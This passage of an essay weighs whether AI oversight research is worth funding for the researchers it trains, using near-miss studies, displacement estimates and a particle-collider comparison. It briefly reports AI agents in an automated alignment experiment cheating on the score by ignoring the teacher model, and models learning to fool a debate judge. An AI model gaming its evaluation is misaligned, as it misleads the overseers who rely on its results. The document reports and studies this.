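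The study's methods would transfer well to AI safety. The school had no official pass mark, but staff generally turned down companies scoring below 3.6. Only 8% of companies scoring between 3.1 and 3.5 got in, compared with 54% of those scoring between 3.6 and 4.0. The researchers checked that scores didn't bunch just above 3.6, as they might if judges were helping their friends, and that companies on each side had similar histories. The only difference they found was in money raised earlier from sources such as family and friends, and they controlled for earlier fundraising. They also looked for signs that losing had demoralised the unsuccessful companies and found none. Only 9% of all applicants to the scheme answered a survey, so the researchers collected outcomes from LinkedIn, Facebook and a business database instead.

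### If a few people matter most

Sceptics of near-miss studies in AI safety reasonably object that the method measures what a programme does for the people it almost rejected, while most of the programme's value may come from a few exceptional people who were never close to rejection. On this view, an organiser might run a bootcamp for 15 people mainly for the best three, who could achieve more than the other 12 combined. The organiser would learn almost nothing about those three by comparing the 15th-ranked applicant with the 16th.

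Defenders of the method answer that exceptional people are also the most likely to succeed without help. Their work may be very valuable, but only the part the programme caused counts as its effect. The Chilean study gives this some support. Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee think schooling had such a large effect at the cutoff because these "close calls" had more to learn than the high scorers and were less likely to find the same help elsewhere. But this is their explanation for the difference between two estimates, and they didn't measure the effect on high scorers directly.

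The disagreement is over whether the value of applicants' work rises faster with their ability than the programme's influence on them falls. Suppose a fellowship raises a borderline applicant's chance of entering the field by 15 percentage points, and a top applicant's by only two. If the top applicant's work is worth more than seven and a half times as much, the programme does more good by admitting the top applicant. Many people in AI safety would find a ratio of 20 or 50 believable, in which case the defenders' answer is true but not enough. The objection is stronger once speed is counted, because bringing in a top researcher six months early could be worth more than bringing in several ordinary researchers who would otherwise never have joined.

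The objection also depends on programmes being able to identify the stars. If they can't, some future stars will be near the cutoff, where a near-miss study would include them. The evidence is slight and mixed. Among the 60 junior researchers whose early ratings were revisited, the two who did best had at first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". But an organiser who has rated hundreds of applicants to short bootcamps can't recall anyone from the bottom tenth of those admitted who ended up in the top tenth.

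Even if exceptional applicants are spread evenly through the list, counting them won't tell us much. If one applicant in 60 is exceptional, the 140 people on each side of the cutoff will include only two or three, and no statistical test can distinguish two from three. Evidence about exceptional applicants has to come from individual histories, such as where an organisation's founders met, what other offers they had, and what they were planning beforehand.

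MATS has some testimony of this kind. One respondent to its 2024 survey wrote that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, "would counterfactually not exist without MATS". The founder of another organisation, Cadenza Labs, thought that probably no version of it would have existed without MATS. Founders are well placed to judge this, so these statements deserve more weight than an answer about whether a blog post would have been written. But AI Safety Camp also lists two founders of Apollo among its alumni. Both programmes may have been necessary, since a founder can need an introduction from one and a mentor from the other. Both could then truthfully claim credit for Apollo, and adding up their claims would count it twice, as with Stickland.

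A near-miss study can show a funder whether a programme of 60 places should grow to 70, because the extra ten people would come from just below the admission cutoff. It is much less useful for deciding whether the programme should exist at all.

### Projects with no list of rejected applicants

Oversight projects seldom choose people in a way that allows these comparisons. The New York authors worked largely under one professor, and there was probably no ranked list of people who just missed joining them. Even with such a list, a group of only eleven authors would have had too few near misses to compare.

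Fellowships are the most promising source of data. A study could compare fellows who worked with an oversight mentor with the people whom that mentor ranked next. Detecting a 15-point effect would take roughly four times as many oversight fellows as the 33 or so that Anthropic may have had. The study would also measure the effect of oversight fellowships, which is not quite the same as the effect of oversight research. If interpretability fellows gain just as much, the gain comes from having a mentor and a stipend. Testing for that means comparing the effects of the two kinds of fellowship, and detecting a 15-point difference between them would take about 270 people in each of four groups, or more than 1,000 altogether.

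Grant programmes allow a comparison closer to the one in the Dutch study. UK AISI's alignment funding drew more than 800 applications for 60 awards, and reviewers presumably scored them. In a few years someone could check whether teams that narrowly won are still working on alignment and whether teams that narrowly lost started anyway. But there are at most 60 winners, most of them not close to the cutoff, so the comparison would detect only a very large effect. Oversight is also just one of the subjects these grants cover.

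For projects that have already finished, the remaining option is to compare the participants with similar people who were never candidates. A researcher could take the doctoral students who entered the same department in the same years as the New York authors, match them on subject and earlier publications, and see how many went into AI safety. This would be cheap and better than having no comparison at all. But matching can use only what is in the records, and they rarely show how much someone already wanted to work on safety, which matters most. Applications, personal statements and emails from before the project would help, if people are willing to share them.

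Future projects could answer this question better by tracking the people they hire as debaters and judges. A debate study needs competent participants but usually doesn't need particular ones, so the objection that mentors must choose their own fellows hardly applies. If 40 suitable students apply for 20 places, the researchers can draw lots, keep in touch with all 40, and find out a few years later how many work in AI safety. Few of these students would already be heading into the field, so the rate without the project should be low. Distinguishing a rate of 10% from one of 2% takes about 135 people in each group, or about seven projects the size of the New York debate study.

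## Do safety teams need them, and does it help when they join AI companies?

Someone who entered AI safety only because of an oversight project still adds little if their employer would otherwise have hired someone just as good. How often this happens is the displacement *d* in the formula for additional people, and it depends on what safety teams are short of.

Safety teams seem to have a greater shortage of supervisors than of applicants. In late 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS Research. He concluded that many talented juniors were entering the field, but that organisations lacked senior people to mentor them and so looked for recruits who could work almost unsupervised from the start. This conclusion rests on impressions rather than counts, but MATS trains new researchers, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the surplus of juniors.

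Suppose a team has five senior researchers who can each supervise three juniors, giving it 15 junior posts. If a 16th good junior applies, either nobody hires that person or someone else misses out, so displacement is nearly complete. If a sixth senior researcher joins, the team gains that person and room for three more juniors. An oversight project may therefore add several people to the field if it produces a future supervisor, but nobody if it produces another good junior.

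Selective hiring could also mean that some posts stay empty until the right person appears, in which case the person hired displaces nobody. But some of the larger organisations told MATS that they had the capacity to grow but that internal headcount limits stopped them. Under a fixed headcount, every hire takes a place that someone else could have had.

Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that run programmes for people in the field, wrote in April 2026 that research posts often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while posts for programme managers, recruiters and other generalists often attract zero to five. Their evidence is their own experience and anecdotes from other organisations, and they were launching a training programme for generalists at the time. Qualified applicants may also differ in ability. If the person hired does work worth 10 units and the runner-up would have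 done work worth 8, the hire adds 2 and displacement is 80%. Kairos and Constellation think the returns from additional researchers are falling, especially outside the top tenth.

The supply is still growing. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Żurek (2026) expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to graduate from research fellowships that year. Kairos and Constellation give the same range, so both figures may come from one estimate. The range also counts some people twice, because fellows often do more than one fellowship. Even so, it is large for a field that Kairos and Constellation estimate has a few thousand researchers.

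Many good candidates don't get a fellowship. When MATS was accepting about 15% of applicants, Kidd wrote that many of those it rejected were very proficient researchers or engineers, some with AI safety experience, who couldn't find anything better. MATS has become much more selective since then.

### References and skills

Hiring managers told MATS that the strongest signal was a reference from someone who had worked directly with the candidate and whose judgement they trusted, ahead of credentials, interviews or publications. So the New York team's connection to Barnes, who commented on its debate paper, looks more important to Rein's later career than a list of skills would suggest.

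A good reference helps the person who has it a lot, but it mostly changes who gets a post, not how many posts there are. The field gains if the reference helps an employer choose a better researcher. Oversight projects may help employers do this because they can last longer than a fellowship. Some interviewees said that three months was often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. The New York debate project ran for most of a year, so its senior members had much longer to see how the others worked. Other interviewees wanted four-week trials, which would let them screen four to five times as many people but produce less research.

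There is less evidence of demand for the particular skills that oversight projects teach. According to Żurek, nearly half of the posts at AI companies on the 80,000 Hours job board required information security skills. The review gives no comparable share for human-subject experiments, evaluation design or oversight research. MATS's interviewees did say that expertise in evaluating language models could get an outside fellow considered for safety research at an AI company. The gaps they named most clearly were research taste (a sense of which questions are worth pursuing) and the ability to navigate a large codebase. Running debates could plausibly develop research taste, but it has little to do with navigating a large codebase.

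The codebase matters because leading AI companies separate safety research from the work of putting its results into products. Researchers test ideas, and engineers try to fit those ideas into a model that must also follow instructions, write good code and get its facts right. Companies fill the engineering jobs largely with existing staff, who know the systems. A former oversight researcher who joins a company will therefore probably do research, and may have little say in whether the company uses the results.

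### Oversight researchers in 2020 and in 2026

Displacement was probably lower for the people who worked on the earliest oversight projects. MATS ran its first programme in winter 2021–22, and most of today's research fellowships started later. In 2020, an employer looking for someone who had run debates between people would have found few candidates outside the small group at OpenAI and its collaborators.

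There were also fewer safety posts in 2020, so the number of candidates per post may have changed less than the number of candidates. That ratio is hard to estimate even now, since the latest high-quality estimate of the field's size that Żurek found dates from 2023. By May of that year, critics were already complaining that training programmes produced more aspiring researchers than there were jobs. MATS replied that its alumni had founded three teams or organisations that were hiring others. In its call for summer 2026, MATS said that around 10% of its alumni, or roughly 45 people, had co-founded AI safety start-ups. Founders do not take existing posts, but they do compete for grants and staff.

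Early entrants have also had time to become the senior people who are now scarce. Barnes went from running debates to founding METR, which employs others. Someone who starts on an oversight project today will need years to become that senior.

Suppose an oversight project causes nine people to take safety posts. The field gains 7.2 people if displacement is 20%, but only 2.7 if it is 70%. Those percentages are guesses, but it seems plausible that displacement differed that much between 2020 and 2026. If so, the careers of early oversight researchers are a poor guide to how many people a new project would add.

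### When AI systems do the research

AI tools are changing which people employers want. In the MATS interviews, some teams at leading AI companies said their way of working had "completely changed" in three years. Senior engineers got more out of AI agents than juniors because they noticed and corrected badly designed code, which juniors often accepted. Organisations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors to carry out technical work and more people with research taste and strategic judgement. They still preferred to hire people who could quickly run experiments on an existing research agenda, but most of the technical organisations expected people who could start new lines of research to become more valuable within two years.

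Those interviews took place a year ago, and AI systems have since done some of the work of oversight researchers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which a weak AI model teaches a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising a system more capable than themselves. The score is

performance gap recovered = (*trained* − *weak*) ÷ (*best* − *weak*)

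where *weak* is the teacher's performance, *trained* is the strong model's performance after learning from the teacher, and *best* is what the strong model could achieve with correct answers to learn from. If the teacher gets 60% right, the best possible result is 80% and the trained model reaches 75%, it has recovered three-quarters of the gap.

Two of Anthropic's researchers spent seven days improving methods from earlier research and recovered 23%. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97%. Their best method recovered 94% on mathematics but only 47% on coding. When Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it produced no statistically significant improvement. Some of the agents also cheated. One ignored the teacher and had the strong model choose the most common answer to each mathematics problem,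 because that answer was usually right. Anthropic's researchers caught and disqualified such entries, and they suggest that checking results could come to limit research more than producing ideas does.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) made a broader comparison. AI agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, in small models, and each kind had several benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers measured how much the agents had closed the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. They then took the geometric mean, which made it hard to do well by fixing one benchmark and neglecting the rest. An agent that closed 64% of the gap on one benchmark and 4% on another would score 16%, compared with 34% under an ordinary average.

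Twenty-eight researchers, with an average of two and a half years in technical AI safety, submitted ideas for seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. But Chen and colleagues also ran the agents 30 times starting from a human idea and 30 times without one, and the human ideas made no clear difference. The agents cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the team paid its human researchers $150 an hour.

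The full paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), includes a test closer to what a company would do. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 brought an early version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8 to an alignment score of 65% on an automated audit. The released model, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Junior researchers whose main skill is trying out training methods against a known benchmark now compete with AI that can do this work very cheaply.

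Human direction still helped when agents had to design the benchmark. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent at Meta build tests for other research agents and revise them over ten rounds. With no human direction, the agent produced a test on which Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100, so the test showed almost nothing about what that model couldn't do. The agent then built a test of whether an author's reply to a reviewer resolves the reviewer's criticism. Opus 5 scored 83.1 on the version built with one sentence of human direction and 65.9 on the version built with detailed instructions and a chosen set of sources. On another test, which asked agents to propose research ideas that earlier work had not ruled out, the corresponding scores were 90.7 and 84.4.

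Each test had only ten tasks, and the agent working alone made a single attempt on a subject it chose itself. The detailed instructions came with a reading list, so it isn't clear how much the instructions alone contributed. A low score can also mean that a test is broken, so Li and colleagues had AI judges check each version. In one version, a judge found that supposedly neutral files gave away the answers. Li and colleagues expect the advantage of human direction to change as models improve.

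These studies are fairly consistent with each other. Human ideas did not help agents raise a score that someone had already chosen, but human direction helped when agents had to decide what to measure. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) divides the work the same way, with agents working on problems that have an easily checked numerical score and people deciding which scores are worth raising. Rein's work on GPQA is experience with the human part, which includes replacing saturated benchmarks and noticing when a high score comes from a trick.

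Automation may make oversight more important. Chen and colleagues cite an argument by Aleksandr Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving that automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, because people's judgement is flawed and they miss the researchers' mistakes. Chen and colleagues include scalable oversight among their examples of such tasks. Companies that hand alignment research to AI agents will need people who can check work they could not have done themselves, and oversight projects study how to do that.

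This need not mean more jobs. If a researcher spends 60% of the week running experiments for one project and 40% directing it, handing all the experiments to agents would free that person to direct two and a half projects. The employer could then run more projects or hire fewer people. Training may also get harder, because juniors have traditionally learned judgement by doing the work that agents now do. A university oversight project could still give them that practice if it doesn't leave all the experiments to agents too.

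### Alumni who build stronger AI

Some people leave safety programmes for capabilities work, meaning work that makes AI systems more powerful. In MATS's 2024 survey, one of 72 respondents (1.4%) had done so. The survey report originally listed five alumni in capabilities work, but MATS issued a correction removing two who had not finished the programme in the period under study. Two of the remaining three had answered too late for the published statistics. Including them would raise the figure to three out of 74 (4.1%).

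It is debatable whether all three belong in the category. One described the job as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic", another was on Anthropic's pretraining team, and the third was at an incubator working on start-ups meant to improve AI safety. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model, so the second job is clearly capabilities work. The incubator job sounds more like safety work.

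Clay estimated that 4.5% of fellows from nine programmes, or around 30 people, were at the leading AI companies but not explicitly on safety teams. This may include some in policy or other jobs that don't make models stronger, and it leaves out fellows doing capabilities work elsewhere.

By 2026 MATS was reporting eight alumni in safety jobs for every one in a capabilities job. If about 80% of all alumni work in safety and the two figures cover the same people, about 10% work in capabilities. The ratio in the 2024 survey was 35 to one, even with independent researchers left out. More alumni may have moved into capabilities since then, or alumni already in capabilities jobs may have been less likely to answer a survey from a safety programme. MATS may also have changed how it classifies jobs.

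### Habryka's objection and Bergal's reply

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, worries about more than how many alumni take capabilities jobs. In a 2026 discussion about whether the field should spend more on attracting and training people, Habryka argued that some of this work is predictably very good for the world and some predictably very bad. Habryka's rough test was what people would have an incentive to do after the programme. By this test, bad programmes mostly send people to places that reward them for building stronger AI or gaining power themselves, while good ones put people where their main incentive is to help others understand what is going on.

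If Habryka is right, a safety job at an AI company is not automatically a success, and the eight-to-one ratio does not answer the objection because it counts such jobs as successes. Among the New York authors, Stickland's move to a government institute and Rein's to an independent evaluator would probably do better on his test than Arnesen's to OpenAI and Michael's to Meta. The test would also cast doubt on Anthropic's fellowship, since the company mainly measures the programme's success by how many fellows it hires. But this means judging people by their employer's incentives. A safety researcher inside a company may find problems that nobody outside could, and Habryka's short test has no obvious way to credit that.

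Another participant in the same discussion argued that efforts to interest people in catastrophic risks had helped to bring about DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and had therefore probably done more harm than good so far. Asya Bergal, who works on Coefficient Giving's team for attracting and training people, replied that anyone who counts those companies against such efforts must also credit the efforts with the wider movement concerned about AI risk. Bergal thought that without that movement, the world would be facing the same risks more blindly, and that AI would have advanced more slowly, but not by enough to make up for this. Habryka had similarly said that harms and benefits should be counted equally broadly, so the two partly agree about the past.

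Bergal also thinks the future harm will be small, because AI now attracts so much money and interest from elsewhere that a few more people barely speed up its progress. This is a good reply to the worry about alumni in capabilities jobs, at least for ordinary recruits. It is a weaker reply to Habryka's point about incentives, which also affect people on safety teams. Bergal's team funds MATS and many similar programmes, so Bergal is partly judging the team's own record.

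### How much harm one capabilities researcher does

Let *h* be the harm done by one extra capabilities researcher, measured against the good done by one extra safety researcher. A programme's net benefit is then

net benefit = *S* − *hC*

where *S* is the number of safety researchers it adds and *C* the number of capabilities researchers. In 2023 MATS judged one more of its typical fellows in safety to be worth five to ten more typical capabilities researchers, which puts *h* between 0.1 and 0.2. It reasoned that most capabilities researchers did work of little consequence, such as image generation, and that safety research had more easy problems left to solve. In the 2026 discussion, MATS raised the figure to about 100, though it did not think ten was unreasonable. That puts *h* between 0.01 and 0.1.

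If eight fellows work in safety for every one in capabilities, the invented programme that placed 48 of its 60 fellows in safety would also have six in capabilities. The table shows its net benefit, measured in safety researchers. The middle column uses the earlier estimate that the programme added only 4.5 people to safety, and assumes that none of the six would otherwise have worked on capabilities. The last column assumes that five of the six would have worked on capabilities anyway.

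| *h* | Everyone counts (48 and 6) | 4.5 added to safety, 6 to capabilities | 4.5 added to safety, 1 to capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 47.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| 0.1 | 47.4 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| 0.2 | 46.8 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| 1 | 42 | −1.5 | 3.5 |
| 10 | −12 | −55.5 | −5.5 |

If everyone counts, the programme does good as long as *h* is below 8. If it added 4.5 people to safety and six to capabilities, *h* must be below 0.75. MATS has a reasonable case for something closer to the last column. It argued in 2023 that most of its fellows would have worked in AI or machine learning anyway, and it paid them much less than an industry internship would have, which should put off people who mainly want a career in AI.

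The harm is small on any of MATS's own values for *h*. But those values describe a typical capabilities researcher, and someone on Anthropic's pretraining team is not typical. If such a person speeds up AI development 50 times as much as a typical one, an *h* of 0.1 becomes 5, and the programme does harm even in the last column.

Another participant in the discussion defended MATS with made-up numbers. Suppose there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme adds 500 to each group. The ratio of capabilities to safety researchers falls from 10:1 to 7:1. This is an improvement if the time left before dangerous AI arrives is inversely proportional to the number of capabilities researchers. The total safety work done in that time is then proportional to the number of safety researchers divided by the number of capabilities researchers, and it rises by about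 43%. On these numbers, one extra capabilities researcher does a tenth as much harm as one extra safety researcher does good, so *h* is 0.1. A small programme would break even only if it added ten people to capabilities for each one it added to safety.

But dangerous AI would also arrive about 5% sooner, so a ten-year wait would shrink by nearly six months. That matters if safety depends on things that more researchers can't speed up, such as new laws or agreements between governments. People who think those matter most should use a much higher *h* than people who think the main shortage is research.

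Safety work and capabilities work are also hard to tell apart, especially at a company. One critic in the discussion worried that some safety research makes current models reliable enough to deploy without helping to control much stronger ones, so in practice it may speed up capabilities. Debate could be an example. When the Google DeepMind team trained a model with a critic, the model stopped learning to fool its judge and also got better at mathematics, and a company would want both. If ten of the invented programme's 48 safety placements were really capabilities work, it would have 38 people in safety and 16 in capabilities. Even if everyone counts, it would then do good only if *h* was below about 2.4.

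## Is trained talent a reason to fund oversight research, or a rationalization?

Almost any demanding research project trains people. Someone who spends a year on interpretability, computer security or crop genetics also learns to design experiments, find mistakes and write up results. Trained talent is therefore a reason to fund oversight research only if an oversight project trains people better, or in scarcer skills, than the next best project would.

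Physicists have had this argument about much larger sums. In January 2019 CERN, the European particle physics laboratory in Geneva, published a design study for a successor to its Large Hadron Collider that would cost €9 billion to €21 billion. Part of the case for it was that it would benefit industry, education and scientific networks. Hossenfelder (2019), in *Particle physicists want money for bigger collider*, agreed that it would but objected that such benefits are "not specific to particle colliders", because any large experiment has them.

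### Two projects at the same price

Suppose a funder can fund one of two $1 million projects. One runs debates between people, and nobody ever uses its findings. The other builds tests for AI models, and a government institute adopts them, which saves the institute four years of a researcher's work. Each project leads five people to take safety jobs and stay for five years. If someone equally good would have filled three of those five jobs anyway, each project adds two people to the field, or ten years of safety work. The debate project is then worth ten years of work, and the testing project is worth 14.

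Choosing the debate project over the other project would give the field four fewer years of safety work, although ten years for $1 million is still cheap. To be the better choice on training alone, the debate project would have to get over 40% more out of the people it trains. Scarcer skills could make up the difference. If so few people can run debates that equally good people would have filled only two of the five posts, the project adds three people and 15 years of work, which is more than the other project adds.

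That leaves out the senior researchers who supervise the work, and safety teams are already short of them. Suppose that for a year the debate project takes three days of a senior researcher's week and the testing project takes one day, and that a year of a senior researcher's time is worth four years of a junior researcher's.

| In years of a junior researcher's work | Debate project | Testing project |
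|---|---|---|
| Work by the people it adds to the field | 15 | 10 |
| Findings that others use | 0 | 4 |
| Senior time spent on supervision | −2.4 | −0.8 |
| Total | 12.6 | 13.2 |

The debate project now comes out slightly behind. It would come out ahead if a year of a senior researcher's work were worth less than two and a half years of a junior researcher's, but nobody has measured that ratio.

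Supervision is easy to overlook because it doesn't appear in the headline amount of a grant. When Anthropic launched its fellowship, it planned to match 10 to 15 fellows with its own researchers for six months. If 12 fellows each took five hours of a mentor's time a week, that would be about 1,560 hours, or nearly ten months of one person's full-time work. The UK AI Security Institute uses expert time before it chooses its projects. According to *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, each shortlisted applicant works with an assigned expert for four weeks on the full application, and a panel that doesn't include those experts then assesses it. Some of the experts' time therefore goes into projects that never start. The institute's researchers can also advise the winners throughout their projects, according to *The Alignment Project*.

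If the research leads nowhere, the supervisor may still learn that a method doesn't work, which has some value. But a funder can often find more money within a year and can't find more senior researchers nearly as fast, so the return on each hour of supervision is probably a better guide than the return on each dollar.

What the money would otherwise have funded also depends on who is spending it. One of Hossenfelder's readers replied that the choice is often between "funding science" and "building a wall", rather than between a good scientific project and a better one. Another answered that physics has a limited research budget, so better projects could have had the money. The second reply applies to a philanthropist with a fixed budget for AI safety, who gives up another safety project to fund debate. The first may apply to an AI company. If it would otherwise have spent the money on making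 its models more powerful, even a mediocre oversight project could be an improvement.

### What funders said before they paid

If nobody cited trained researchers as a benefit until after the oversight methods had gone unused, defending the research on those grounds looks like an excuse. The benefit might still be real, but it can't have been anyone's reason for choosing the research.

When OpenAI announced *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* in February 2019, it was looking for people who already had the skills. OpenAI researchers had helped organise a workshop with social scientists at Stanford and kept meeting with them afterwards. They wanted the social scientists to improve the research. OpenAI didn't mention training anyone as a benefit in the announcement.

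By the end of 2023, OpenAI was offering $10 million in grants through its *Superalignment Fast Grants* programme and was "especially excited to bring new people into the field". Applicants needed no earlier work on alignment, and graduate students could get $150,000 for a year, half as a stipend and half for computing and research. Scalable oversight was one of the listed subjects. But OpenAI said it wanted newcomers for the "enormous contributions" they could make to a young field with many solvable problems, so it still expected its return mainly in research.

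Anthropic's 2024 fellowship announcement is the clearest example of a funder naming trained talent as a goal from the start, rather than as a later rationalization. Anthropic designed the fellowship to "accelerate AI safety research and foster research talent", and aimed it mainly at mid-career technical professionals who wanted to move into safety.

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, launched in 2025, is a less clear case. On the project's website, the institute calls expanding the field "a shared international priority", and its guidance welcomes applicants who are only beginning to explore the subject. But the published criteria for the first stage are whether a proposal is relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team is likely to deliver. None of them covers training, and the last favours people with a track record. The project's other funders could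 apply their own criteria, so some may have given credit for training.

Talent became a stated aim over time. Open Philanthropy didn't mention it in its reasons for funding Ought in 2018, OpenAI wanted experienced people in 2019, and by 2024 Anthropic was naming it explicitly. We would expect this change if supporters fell back on talent once companies failed to adopt the methods, but also if the field grew from a few small teams into one that needed staff. We can't tell from these documents which happened.

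The three later programmes each covered several research areas and gave the same reasons for all of them. None of the funders claimed that oversight trains people better than interpretability does. This damages the talent defence, because the funders' argument for paying to train new safety researchers gave no reason to have them work on oversight in particular.

### The same excuse for other research

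Supporters of oversight research can test themselves by asking whether they would accept the talent defence for research they dislike. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a 2023 essay, comes close to applying this test. It argues at length against interpretability as a way to reduce the risks from AI, yet grants that the subject is very good at attracting junior researchers. In June 2023, 14 of the 16 research projects at the end of ARENA, an AI safety training programme, were about interpretability. Interpretability hackathons drew about three times as many participants as hackathons on other subjects.

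The essay considers this a weak defence. It argues that most of the recruits would then be better off working on something else, and lists building an oversight system among the more promising options. Anyone who agrees can't consistently defend oversight by the number of people it trained. Ordinary software engineering also trains people whom safety teams later hire. Arnesen, for example, came to oversight from Amazon's advertising division, but that doesn't give a safety funder a reason to pay for advertising software.

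A supporter of oversight research can agree that capabilities research trains future safety researchers, value that training as highly as the same training from an oversight project, and still oppose capabilities research because of the harm it does, without being inconsistent. But their decision then depends on the other effects of the research rather than on the training.

Another of the essay's objections applies equally well to oversight. Pursuing several aims at once is hard, so it is usually better to pursue each one separately. A funder who wants people who can run experiments on human judgement could pay for a course in that, and choose research projects only for their likely findings. The usual answer is that people learn research by doing it. The New York team learned why comparison groups should start on the same day by failing to start theirs together, and a course might not have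 taught this as well. That answer is plausible, but nobody seems to have compared a good course with a year on an oversight project.

Supporters should also be able to name a result that would make them give up the defence. Otherwise they can count any outcome as a success. If a former member joins a safety team, supporters can say the project trained a safety researcher, and if one decides, like Collman, that debate won't do much good, they can say it taught sound judgement.

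A fair supporter might agree in advance to drop the claim if former oversight researchers proved no better at designing evaluations than former interpretability researchers who had equally good mentors, or if experimental psychologists could do the same work after a month's introduction. The METR productivity trial already counts a little against the claim, because its two leaders had no visible background in oversight.

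Anthropic's announcement set a goal that the programme could fail to meet, that every fellow would produce a paper as first or joint first author. But the fellows could all do that and then leave the field. The announcement set no target for how many should still be working on safety a year or two later.

### Skills that no product needs yet

The best answer to the comparison with the next best project is that such a project can't teach some of these skills. AI companies mostly train their models on tasks whose results somebody can check, so a product team has little reason to test whether a judge can tell which of two experts is lying about a text the judge can't read. If companies will need to do this when their systems become harder to supervise, research that nobody has adopted may be the only place to learn it for now.

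Hossenfelder's readers raised the same point about colliders. When Hossenfelder suggested pausing particle physics for about 20 years, until there was better technology or firmer predictions, one reader objected that the people who know how to build and run these experiments would leave, students would choose other fields, and restarting would cost more. Hossenfelder answered that a tenth of the present physicists would be enough to pass on the knowledge, and that scientists write papers so that knowledge doesn't get lost. Hossenfelder later described the one-tenth figure as invented on the fly.

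The history of debate research gives each side some support. The New York team repeated a mistake that Irving and Askell had already described in print, but the UK institute's safety case sketch builds on knowledge of a flaw in debate that anyone could have gotten from published work.

Even if trained talent is a good reason to fund oversight research, it supports keeping a small group at work, not training as many people as possible. A handful of people who have run debates could teach others when the need arises. The argument also depends on how much of the skill is unique to oversight. Psychology laboratories teach people to run experiments on judgement, and courts have long experience of opposing advocates arguing before someone who didn't witness the events.

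### Training as partial insurance

Nobody knows yet which oversight methods will work. A funder in that position can reasonably count training as partial insurance, because a project that fails as research may still leave trained people behind. The expected value of a project is then

expected value = *q*(*F* + *T*) + (1 − *q*)*rT*

where *q* is the chance that others use the findings, *F* is what the findings are worth if they do, *T* is the value of the training, and *r* is the share of that value that survives if nobody uses the method.

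A funder might have to choose between two projects. The first has a 10% chance of producing findings worth 100 years of a researcher's work, and it also provides training worth 10 years. The second employs established researchers who have a 12% chance of producing equally valuable findings but will learn nothing they can use elsewhere. The second project has an expected value of 12 years. If the training keeps all its value when the method fails, the first has an expected value of 20 years, so the funder should choose it even though it is less likely to succeed.

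| Share of the training's value that survives failure (*r*) | Value of the project that trains people | Value of the rival |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20 | 12 |
| Half | 15.5 | 12 |
| None | 11 | 12 |

If the rival also provided training worth 10, and all of it survived failure, the rival would be worth 22 and would again be the better choice. Value that survives failure is a reason to prefer a project only over alternatives that would leave less behind.

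General skills, such as designing a fair experiment, keep their value if debate fails, but many other projects teach them. Skill at writing rules for debates is much rarer, but hardly anyone will need it if debate never works. The talent defence is therefore strongest for skills that few other projects teach but that are useful well beyond oversight. Rein's work on questions that experts can answer and other people can't is the best candidate so far, because it has a clear counterpart in METR's later measurements.

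A large funder can also spread its risk in other ways, such as paying for several methods at once, so it should count training at its expected value, with no extra credit for reducing risk. On present evidence, training is a good reason to pick one oversight project over another with similar prospects, or to have students run a study that contractors could have run. It is a weak reason to choose oversight over another kind of safety research, because nobody has shown that oversight trains people better.

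### How economists counted the collider's students

The economists Florio, Forte and Sirtori put a price on this kind of benefit in *Forecasting the Socio-Economic Impact of the Large Hadron Collider* (2016), which adds up the collider's costs and benefits from 1993 to 2025. The collider smashes particles together to study what matter is made of, and in 2012 it led to the discovery of the Higgs boson. Nobody knows of a practical use for that discovery, so the economists set the value of future applications at zero. Their analysis is therefore unusually close to the talent defence, which also concerns what a project was worth if nobody uses what it found.

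They calculated the net present value,

NPV = Σ (*Bₜ* − *Cₜ*) ÷ (1 + *r*)^*t*

where *Bₜ* and *Cₜ* are the benefits and costs in year *t* and *r* is here a discount rate of 3% a year, so that €100 in ten years' time counts as about €74 today. A positive total means that the collider was worth more than it cost.

To value the training, Florio and colleagues estimated that about 36,800 students and postdoctoral researchers would work on the collider over the period. In a survey, they asked 384 current and former students and postdocs how much more they earned, or expected to earn, because of that work. Those who already had jobs elsewhere put the difference at 9.3% on average. Florio and colleagues added 2.5 percentage points because some had moved from research into better-paid work, and applied the resulting 11.8% to a 40-year career.

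This came to €5.5 billion, or about €150,000 per person. It was the largest benefit, a third of the €16.4 billion total. The rest came mainly from new technology and free software, from visitors and media coverage, and from the public's willingness to pay for knowledge for its own sake. The collider cost €13.5 billion, so its benefits exceeded its costs by €2.9 billion. Without the training, they would have fallen €2.6 billion short.

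The result therefore depends heavily on how much more former students earn. If everything else in the analysis stayed the same, a premium below about 5.6% would turn the total negative. Florio and colleagues acknowledge that they would ideally have compared former students with similar people who had never worked on the collider, but most of the students had arrived too recently. People who get to work at CERN are likely to be talented already, and the survey can't separate what they learned there from the ability they already had. Florio and colleagues found it striking that current and former students gave nearly the same figure, and took this as a sign that both groups knew the job market, but both may have heard the same stories about it.

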